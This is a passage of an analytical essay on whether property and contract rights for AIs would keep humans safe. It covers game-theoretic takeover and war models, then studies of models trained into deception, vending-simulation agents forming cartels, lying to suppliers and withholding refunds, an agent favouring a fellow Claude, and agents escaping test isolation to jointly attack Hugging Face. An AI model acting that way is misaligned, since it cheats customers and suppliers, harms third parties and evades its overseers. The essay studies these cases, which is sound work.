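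### How contracts turn one encounter into many

Contracts solve a smaller version of the same problem. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer values some goods at 6, their owner values them at 1, and they agree on a price of 3. Without courts, the buyer could take the goods and refuse to pay, or the seller could take the money and deliver nothing. Each expects to be cheated, so they don't trade. A court that enforces the deal reduces the payoff from cheating from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 each side gets from an honest trade. Both then keep their word, usually without going to court.

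A court can enforce a contract in which people give an AI computing time and it designs a vaccine for them. It couldn't enforce a contract in which humans and AIs agree not to destroy each other, because no court would be left after a breach. Trades can also be repeated, while a successful attack happens only once because it leaves nobody to trade with. If each side gains 3 units per trade and a successful attack would gain it 5,000, trading has gained it more after 1,667 trades.

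Salib and Goldstein do not discount later gains, and say that doing so would generally require more trades. Discounting could also mean that no number of trades was enough. If trades are worth 3 each before discounting, and each is discounted by 0.1 per cent relative to the one before, an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is better. Trades worth 6 each would bring the total to 6,000 and make peace better than attacking. Peace therefore requires patient AIs or large trades, much as in Thompson's model of AIs that skim from human output.

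Trade is worth starting only if the other side is likely enough to trade too. Suppose a lasting trade relationship is worth 6,000 to an AI, and the AI gets nothing if it trades while humans attack. It will trade only if it thinks humans are more than 50 per cent likely to trade too. If the relationship is worth 20,000, a chance of about 6 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein would therefore rather grant rights too early than too late, because granting them to AIs that humans could still dominate requires humans to give something up, which makes it a more believable sign of peaceful intentions than a statement of them.

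An AI's right to make contracts depends on other rights. The AI must be able to own property, or it can't keep its earnings. It must also be able to sue in tort, which means claiming damages from people who wrongfully harm it or its property. Otherwise, people could extort a deal by threatening to smash its computers. Corporations already have all of these rights. Filan asked Salib whether reputation could replace the right to sue, since most people never sue a shop. Salib replied that reputation works best in small groups whose members deal with each other often, and that large economies of strangers also need courts.

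Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases both groups were human, and neither could permanently do without the other's labour.

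### When the AIs need nothing from people

Salib and Goldstein say their proposal won't restrain an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and gains nothing from human work. AIs might still buy land and minerals from people, but people can sell each plot only once. Marta already has only a garden to sell, and no labour. For the long run, Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, though they accept Noah Smith's point that it fails if energy is what limits AIs.

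War could also start before trade ends. If both sides know that trade will stop being worthwhile in ten years, they expect a war then, and each has reason to strike first. Filan added that trade might make this worse, because an AI could use the chips people sell it to prepare for war. Salib thinks people should be "medium worried" about this. He notes that the United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources but finds it cheaper to buy coffee. His argument requires only that neither side can predict when trade will end. In the meantime, people could make an AI's rights conditional on following rules that slow the growth of AI power.

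The damage a war would do gives people some protection even when they would probably lose. Suppose humans and AIs contest 100 units, a war would destroy 20, and the AIs would have a 95 per cent chance of winning the rest. On average, a war would leave the AIs with 76 units and humans with 4. Any deal that leaves humans with between 4 and 24 units is better for both sides. If the war would destroy only 2 units, the range shrinks to between 4.9 and 6.9. Salib and Goldstein suggest preserving this protection with a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. People could live without those chips much more easily than AIs could.

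A deal can still fail if the two sides disagree about who would win a fight. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects 56 of the 80 units that survive, and no division of the 100 units can satisfy both. Drawing on research on wars between countries, Salib says uncertainty alone doesn't cause fights if both sides estimate the odds the same way. When Filan suggested small contests to reveal who is stronger, Salib agreed that good tests of AI abilities might provide the same information more safely. Goldstein has written a draft paper on whether humans and AIs will go to war.

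### Assadi's case for people who no longer work

Assadi wants AIs to own property because he expects, as Hanson did, that AI owners would see robbing humans as a precedent that threatens their own holdings. This reason doesn't depend on human labour, so he expects AI owners to leave alone even people who live entirely on their investments.

Assadi asks why the other forty-nine American states don't take everything in Alaska, which is worth about a trillion dollars. They could easily win a war, and they have enough votes to change the constitution. Each American outside Alaska would gain about $3,000. Assadi thinks some Americans would object out of sympathy, but that the main obstacle is that it would damage everyone's trust in property rights. If Alaskans could lose everything, so could Texans, and people would invest less.

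His example of such damage is Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned grain between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP interview he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 per cent of their people. There was also a civil war at the time, so not all of this was due to the loss of property rights. The Bolsheviks also took property from people whose work the country needed, and Filan objects that if humans produced nothing, taking their property would not reduce output in this way.

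Assadi replies that AIs would produce less if they feared losing their property once they became obsolete. He also suggests, without relying on it, that some AIs might want to retire. He asks why people couldn't be upgraded too, if AIs could avoid becoming obsolete through upgrades. Filan thinks AIs would be easier to upgrade, because engineers can inspect and change their internal workings more easily than those of a human brain. Assadi answers that a computer copy of a human brain would have the same advantage, but this would help Marta only if she were willing to become one.

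Assadi also argues that respect for property doesn't depend on a human instinct that AIs might lack. Hunter-gatherers often require a skilled hunter to share his kill, and may mock, shun or even murder one who refuses. Secure private property became common only in large societies, where it helped strangers coordinate. This makes it more plausible that AIs would adopt private property, but not that they would extend it to humans.

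Denying AIs property might itself unite them against people, because giving rights only to humans would put all AIs in the same excluded group. Assadi points to slave revolts, such as the one in Haiti that ended with a massacre of the remaining French in 1804.

Assadi puts the chance of the sudden jump in AI ability that would defeat his argument at 5 to 10 per cent. The jump would come from AIs improving their own software, and would happen only if each doubling of total research effort more than doubled the software's efficiency. He thinks there is about an even chance that AI research has recently met this condition, but expects progress to slow when AIs have to rely on a fixed stock of chips and generate all their own data.

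### Patel's comparison with pensioners

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AIs could support people without loving them, much as American taxpayers support old people. He says Americans who earn 100,000 dollars or more give up roughly a fifth of their income for this purpose. Few would give this money to a stranger voluntarily, but paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or moving abroad. At a tax rate of 99 per cent, however, many workers would leave, and AIs might too.

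How much tax AIs would pay depends on what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose an AI company's wealth grows by 20 per cent a year before tax if it rents factories and power stations from humans, and by 12 per cent if it builds its own settlement in a desert. It will stay as long as the tax takes less than 40 per cent of its returns. Patel expects AIs that work with humans to outgrow those that leave, because humans start with nearly all the factories and computers. Once AIs have their own, a company in the desert might grow by 19 per cent a year, and the highest tax AIs would accept would fall to 5 per cent.

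In the earlier dilution example, AIs own 1,187 units after thirty years and earn about 237 a year. Even a 5 per cent tax on those earnings would raise nearly 12 a year, while people's own 231 units earn only about 7. A moderate tax could therefore more than double human income without driving AIs away, as long as somebody still collected it for people.

A commenter replying to Patel's essay doubts that people would keep political power after losing all their economic power. The commenter knows of few or no groups that have done so, and cites the European aristocracy. Patel had argued that the American government still governs Apple under eighteenth-century institutions. The commenter answers, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that governments have so far needed human workers, and adds that AIs might persuade people to give up control voluntarily.

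Patel's comparison has the same weakness as Barnett's, because workers expect to grow old but AIs will never be human. Pensioners can also vote. Salib and Goldstein instead compare AIs to foreign companies and many immigrants, who can't vote. Governments rarely tax these groups so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would end the trade they bring, so Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs might not need votes either. If AIs ran the government, humans would be in the foreigners' position, and Marta, who brings in no trade, could expect less restraint than a foreign company.

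### Rich AIs that also break the law

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes objects that an AI with open-ended goals would gain most by both owning property and breaking the law. A right to earn money honestly doesn't remove the gains from fraud. Suppose an AI could steal 10 units from a pension fund with a 5 per cent chance of discovery. Only a fine above 200 units would deter it. If the AI learned to cut the chance of discovery to 0.5 per cent, the fine would have to be above 2,000.

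Salib answers that a court can at least take something from an AI that has property. He compares such an AI to Jeff Bezos, who could in principle steal the money in Amazon's accounts and flee to Russia, but earns more by staying in business. People can punish an AI that owns nothing only by switching it off or retraining it, which it already expects. An AI with property can face a small fine for a small offence and lose everything for a serious one. This is a good answer for crimes that people can detect, but Byrnes's objection still holds for those they can't, which an AI's legal income would help to pay for.

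Salib and Goldstein also address the worry that wealth would help AIs defeat humanity. They argue that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights delay the war, though they admit that the delay could make it more destructive. Suppose war is certain without rights and humans lose it half the time. If rights reduce the chance of war to 40 per cent but humans then lose 95 per cent of wars, the risk of defeat falls from 50 to 38 per cent. But if the chance of war without rights is only 60 per cent, the same change raises the risk of defeat from 30 to 38 per cent. The case for rights therefore depends on how accurately the first payoff table represents the danger under present law.

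AI ownership would dilute people's share of wealth faster, even if every AI obeyed the law. The profits from a company's AI belong to its shareholders, but an AI that owned itself could reinvest its profits, and its wealth would then compound as in Millidge's account of capital. Salib and Goldstein answer that trade makes both sides richer in absolute terms, but that doesn't help people much if AIs outbid them for land. If AIs end up with most of the wealth, they may also defend each other's property but not people's, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Assadi relies on the weaker AIs to prevent this.

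### What companies would get for making an AI that owns itself

Filan suspects that AI rights would effectively pause AI development, because companies could no longer profit from the AIs they built. Assadi sees a benefit in this. A company could recover its costs only if its AI wanted to repay them, so it would have a strong commercial reason to get the AI's goals right. But a misaligned AI could act generous during training and keep its wages afterwards.

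Salib suggests that an AI could instead owe its makers 15 or 20 per cent of its revenue until investors had received, for example, a hundred times what they put in. If they had invested 1 billion dollars, an AI paying 15 per cent would reach that limit after earning about 667 billion. Until then, any shares Marta owned in the company would carry a claim on the AI's income. After that, the claim would end and the AI would keep everything it earned.

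### Design choices that affect human owners

Hanson, Grace and Assadi all want humans and AIs to share a legal system, which would mean a single land registry for both. But Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs some rights that humans have, including rights to privacy, to reproduce and to improve themselves. Different rules for AIs would distinguish the two groups more sharply. One compromise would be to apply the same rules on property titles and contracts to both, but give powerful AIs extra duties, as banks and public companies have duties that a corner shop does not.

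**Which AIs can own property.** Salib would not let AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, own property because it can't make plans in the wider world. Assadi would require an AI to have goals that stay the same from one task to the next, and doubted that Claude Opus 4.5 had them. It is also unclear what counts as one owner, because the law could treat a million copies of a model that share a goal as a single company or as a million separate owners. The choice would matter a great deal if AIs could vote.

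**Caps on holdings.** A limit of 10 million euros per AI would do little to slow the dilution of the human share of wealth if an AI could make a hundred copies of itself that together held a billion. A cap would have to apply to all copies together or to the total share of wealth that AIs may own. A cap on the total share would protect the human share directly, but it would give every AI that reached the limit the same reason to want it abolished. Salib and Goldstein prefer to limit how AIs use their wealth, such as by banning them from buying weapons or political influence.

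**Liability.** If an AI that owns itself damages Marta's house, its maker may no longer be able to control it. Salib would therefore make the AI itself pay most of the damages, and would also hold the maker liable if the maker had trained the AI carelessly. A new AI may have little money, but the law could deny it bankruptcy and make it pay out of later earnings. If it owed Marta 300,000 euros, had 50,000 and could spare 25,000 a year, she would have to wait ten years for the full amount. Filan suggested requiring the AI to buy insurance from its maker, but then agreed with Salib that the maker, as the only seller, could charge the AI far too much.

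**Reporting and monitoring.** An AI that seemed to value paperclips might have to report how it used its metal. Salib would allow close monitoring to catch crimes, but not to force an AI to do whatever a company wanted, since that would again give the AI a reason to attack. The rules also have to be light enough for AIs to stay in the system, for the same reason as Patel's taxes.

**A built-in duty to obey the law.** Salib and Goldstein mention a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AIs to want to comply with the law, and would add fines and other external penalties. If it worked, such training would be the best answer to Byrnes, because an AI that wanted to obey the law would do so even when nobody could catch it. But this would protect Marta only as long as the law did. If the legislature cancelled human titles, a law-abiding AI at the land registry would delete her entry.

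## What present AI agents do when they trade, compete and act in groups

The legal proposals assume that an agent with something to lose will find honest trade worthwhile. Nobody can yet test this on AIs that own property, but researchers have trained language models to win customers, let them haggle over people's real belongings and had them run competing businesses.

### Training models to win an audience

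A company that sells through AI has reason to keep whichever version sells most. To test how this affects a model's honesty, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote two sales pitches for the same electronics product. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, read both pitches and picked one. El and Zou then trained that model on the pitch most customers preferred. They did this for 1,024 products, and did the same with campaign statements for 1,024 political candidates and social media posts about 1,024 news articles. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

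Nobody rewarded the models for lying, and they had instructions to stay truthful. Afterwards, GPT-4o compared each model's texts about new products, candidates and events with the source material and flagged false claims. The table shows the results for the second version of the training.

| Setting | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Texts with false claims before training | Texts with false claims after training |
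|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. Campaign statements became more populist, with more attacks on "the radical progressive left". Both models' social media posts encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often.

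Most of the paper's best-known figures pair a gain in one model with a harm in another, which makes the trade-off look neater than it is. The abstract sets a 6.3 per cent rise in sales beside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from two versions of Llama trained in different ways. The version with the 6.3 per cent gain misrepresented products only 5.7 per cent more often than before. For elections, the 4.9 per cent gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases of 22.3 per cent in disinformation and 12.5 per cent in populism come from Qwen. Only the social media figures, 7.5 per cent more engagement and 188.6 per cent more disinformation, come from a single model.

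The evidence on sales is the weakest. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times. In two of the three rounds, it flagged 2.54 per cent of Llama's pitches both before and after training, so the average increase comes entirely from the other round. Qwen's false pitches rose by about 40 per cent, but only from roughly 9 in 1,024 to 13, and the training hardly made Qwen more persuasive.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). False claims can't be the main reason, since the share of pitches containing one had risen by only 0.3 percentage points. Deception in sales looks more like a by-product of learning to persuade than the reason the model won. On social media, where the share of Qwen's posts that were false rose by about 3 percentage points, lies could account for more of the gain.

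The results also depend on how the simulated audience is described. When El and Zou used age, income and education instead of life stories, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18 per cent on average and populism by 19 per cent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6 per cent. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the change may come from further training of any kind rather than from competition.

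In Mohseni's model, AIs that give less to people become more common because they keep more resources. Customers' choices play a similar role in El and Zou's work by determining which texts the next version learns from, though none of these models keeps any resources. If such a model sold Marta a heater that didn't work as advertised, she would hand over her money voluntarily and her title to the house would be unaffected. American law prohibits deceptive selling, so she would have a legal complaint if she found out.

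Developers can refuse to train models for some purposes. OpenAI's training service rejected the election task when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on it, but they found no comparable block on training a model to sell things or attract attention.

### Price cartels and missing refunds

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives each model a simulated vending machine, $500 and a year to make money. *Vending-Bench 2* scores the model on its final bank balance, so the model loses no points for how it earned the money. In the competitive version, the arena, several models run machines at the same location. A page of notes titled *Andon Labs* quotes the instructions given to one of Anthropic's models, which warned that only the most profitable agents would continue after a year and the others would be shut down.

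Some models responded by fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in 2026, recruited all three of its competitors into a cartel, according to Claude World. Collusion did not decline steadily in its successors. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fewer cartels, none of the earlier models' deception, and lower earnings. Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

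Sellers can profit by forming a cartel, but each can profit more by cheating on it. Suppose two vending machine operators buy sodas for $1 each and together sell 100 a day at $1.50, for a joint profit of $50. If they agree to charge $2.50 and still sell 80, they make $120, or $60 each. But if one secretly charges $2.40 and attracts all the customers, it makes $112. Opus 5 often cheated. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for a GPT model and one for a Kimi model.

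Agreements like these would weaken the protection that Henry Thompson expects people to get from switching to a rival AI. In the vending tests, agents agreed on soda prices without being told to, but the agreements often failed. Agents that cheat each other would give people some protection, but people could not rely on it.

Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing products between machines or setting minimum prices. An AI with a target to meet can treat a rule as an obstacle even if it has absorbed human legal traditions, as Barnett expects AIs to do.

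Customers with faulty goods received few refunds. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 lied to customers about refunds, and in its review of the year the model listed refund avoidance as a strategy that had saved it hundreds of dollars. Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six arena games. Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 also refused refunds. A customer owed $3.50 has a small property claim, but in these games the customer received only what the agent chose to pay.

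### Lies to suppliers and goods nobody paid for

In the September tests, models also deceived suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number.

Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 per soda. It told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discount it had requested but not received, and the second supplier matched that price. The lie saved it 35 cents a can, about a quarter of what it had been paying. In another run, it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and claimed that a previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts.

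OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol went further by keeping goods that a supplier had never charged it for and selling stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Keeping such goods is the closest these tests come to expropriation. If a supplier mistakenly sends two crates instead of one, the second still belongs to the supplier, and the agent keeps it because the supplier hasn't noticed. Thompson's model predicts this kind of loss, in which each item is too small for the owner to pursue.

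Fable 5 planned to become a competitor's wholesaler, which would have made the competitor depend on it for stock and let it influence the competitor's prices. Fable 5 would have gained power over the competitor while the competitor still owned its machine. Millidge worries about a similar situation on a larger scale, in which people keep their titles while AIs make the decisions.

### Whether misconduct pays

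If markets reliably rewarded deception, the most deceptive models should have earned the most. The results of the single-player game don't show this.

| Model | Average balance after one year | Conduct towards suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competing quotes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied and hid duplicate shipments |
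| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented competing quotes |

The most profitable model was also the honest one. A very capable agent may have better ways to make money than lying, such as choosing the right products and prices. But Sol earned 93 per cent as much while lying, and it won three of the four arena games against Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5. The models differ in much besides honesty, and nobody has shown what each would have earned if it had behaved differently. The successful lie about soda prices shows that deception can be profitable in a single deal, even if it isn't the reason an agent earns a lot over a year.

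Real businesses have so far been harder for agents than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. Eight of the businesses listed there, including a same-day printing service for funeral programmes, had made a combined 11 sales and a combined loss of $1,142. Agents that lose money can't build up capital, so selection in which AIs grow by reinvesting their profits is not happening in this group.

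### People with weaker agents got worse prices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and their belongings, unlike the vending machine simulation, where customers and suppliers were simulated. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. An AI agent then represented each employee for a week in an online marketplace, with a budget of 100 dollars. The agents posted advertisements, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, without checking with the people they represented.

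Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one run counted, and the employees didn't know which until the end. It was one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

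In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more on average, and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less. These differences were 12 to 13 per cent of the mean price, which was about 20 dollars. Someone who bought ten items and sold ten through Haiku would have been about 51 dollars worse off than with Opus. Opus sold one broken folding bike for 65 dollars, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for 38.

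The estimates are somewhat uncertain because the agents chose whom to deal with. Opus may have found better opportunities rather than bargained harder, though people would still have been better off with it as their agent. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no clear effect on prices, so people could not make up for a weak model with firmer instructions.

People with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. With so few people, that split could easily be due to chance.

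If people can't tell that they are losing, they have no reason to change agents or complain. Suppose Marta's agent sells the strip of her garden for 13 per cent less than a better agent would have got. On a price of 30,000 euros she loses about 4,000, and she may still be satisfied with the sale. The experiment doesn't show that the percentage would be the same for land, and she might take more care over a garden than over a used bike. But a small difference in agents' skill could be worth a lot of money when they trade land or shares.

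These losses resemble the small leak in Millidge's argument, for which he had no measurement. In Project Deal the money went to colleagues with better agents, so people as a whole lost nothing. They would lose money overall only if the better agents were trading for themselves. No one has yet run an experiment in which AIs keep their gains.

One small incident bears on whether AIs would favour each other. An employee let her agent buy something for itself for less than 5 dollars. It offered 3 dollars for 19 ping-pong balls and explained that they were a gift to Claude. The seller's agent accepted at once and expressed delight that the balls were going to "a fellow Claude". The seller may have been happy with the price, but the agent was supposed to represent the seller, and it responded warmly to the buyer because the buyer was the same kind of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection depends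 on AIs treating each other differently from humans when much more is at stake. Researchers could test for this by telling agents, at random, that the other side was a person or a copy of themselves, and comparing the prices.

Project Deal was also a friendly market among colleagues. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, is closer to ordinary commerce because consumers' agents deal with businesses' agents. The agents search, ask questions, negotiate and pay, and researchers can measure how much consumers gain and how easily a business can manipulate the consumers' agents. The software is open source, so others can add new kinds of market, including ones with rules of ownership.

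### Rules of property and joint attacks

In all these markets, people had set the rules of ownership in advance. Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, studied how language models behave without such rules. Their agents needed food and land, and could farm, trade or rob each other. At first the agents were often in conflict, much as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described life without a government. Over time they submitted to stronger agents, until one ruled all the others and the group became peaceful.

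The order that emerged depended on a single ruler, so it was closer to Olson's settled bandit than to the shared law that Hanson and Grace describe. The simulation is weak evidence about what AIs would choose, because the models are several generations old, the researchers gave the agents their motives and the option of submitting, and the models had probably learned about Hobbes from training data. The simulation also included no humans, so it can't show whether agents that make peace with each other would extend that peace to a group that has nothing to offer them.

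An incident in July 2026 is better evidence about agents acting together against an outsider. It began in a test of hacking skills in which OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

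METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They broke into Hugging Face's systems because doing so looked useful for their task. They were not hostile to the company and had no use for its property beyond the test. Researchers expect indifferent agents to come into conflict with owners in this way.

Hanson and Grace hope that plots against a weaker party will leak. If 700 members of a conspiracy each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them would is less than one in a thousand. The actual agents were far from independent, since they came from one developer and were working on the same test. About 500 agents on the board did not join the attack, but an agent that stays out protects the victim only if it also warns somebody. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging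 Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

The incident shows that a large group of agents can coordinate against an owner faster than the people in charge of the agents can work out what happened. It does not show that the agents would have divided up Hugging Face's property or recognised each other's claims to it. The agents owned no property, so they had no reason to fear a precedent, and Hanson and Assadi rely on that fear.

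### How far the evidence reaches

Most of this evidence concerns models from a few companies. In Project Deal every agent was a version of Claude, and in El and Zou's experiments all of the simulated customers were the same model. Tests on such similar models can't show how much the aims and weaknesses of many AIs would differ. Conduct also changes quickly between releases, as it did from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. A developer can apparently remove one kind of misconduct within a few months while leaving others in place.

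Simulated money can make agents' behavior look worse or better than it would be with real money. An agent may lie more readily if it suspects that the supplier doesn't exist, but an agent with 500 dollars and one vending machine has little opportunity to do anything worse than cheat on a refund. The fixed end date also affects the results. An agent that knows the game will stop after a year has little reason to protect its reputation in the last week, while one that owned a business indefinitely would have more reason to.

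None of the agents owned anything after the experiments ended, so none of these studies tests the central claim of the property-rights proposals. A closer test would give ten agents separate property that they kept from one game to the next, and add an eleventh participant that owned a lot but produced nothing. The agents would be allowed to vote to divide up its property. Researchers could vary whether the eleventh participant was described as a human, an outdated AI or a copy of the others, and see whether the agents that took its property later took each other's.

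People could also stop every agent in these studies. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had traced the attack to them, and Andon Labs can end a game at any time. A misaligned agent may therefore behave well only until people can no longer stop it. Misconduct under these conditions is easier to interpret. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 cheated suppliers while their testers could read their reasoning and notes.
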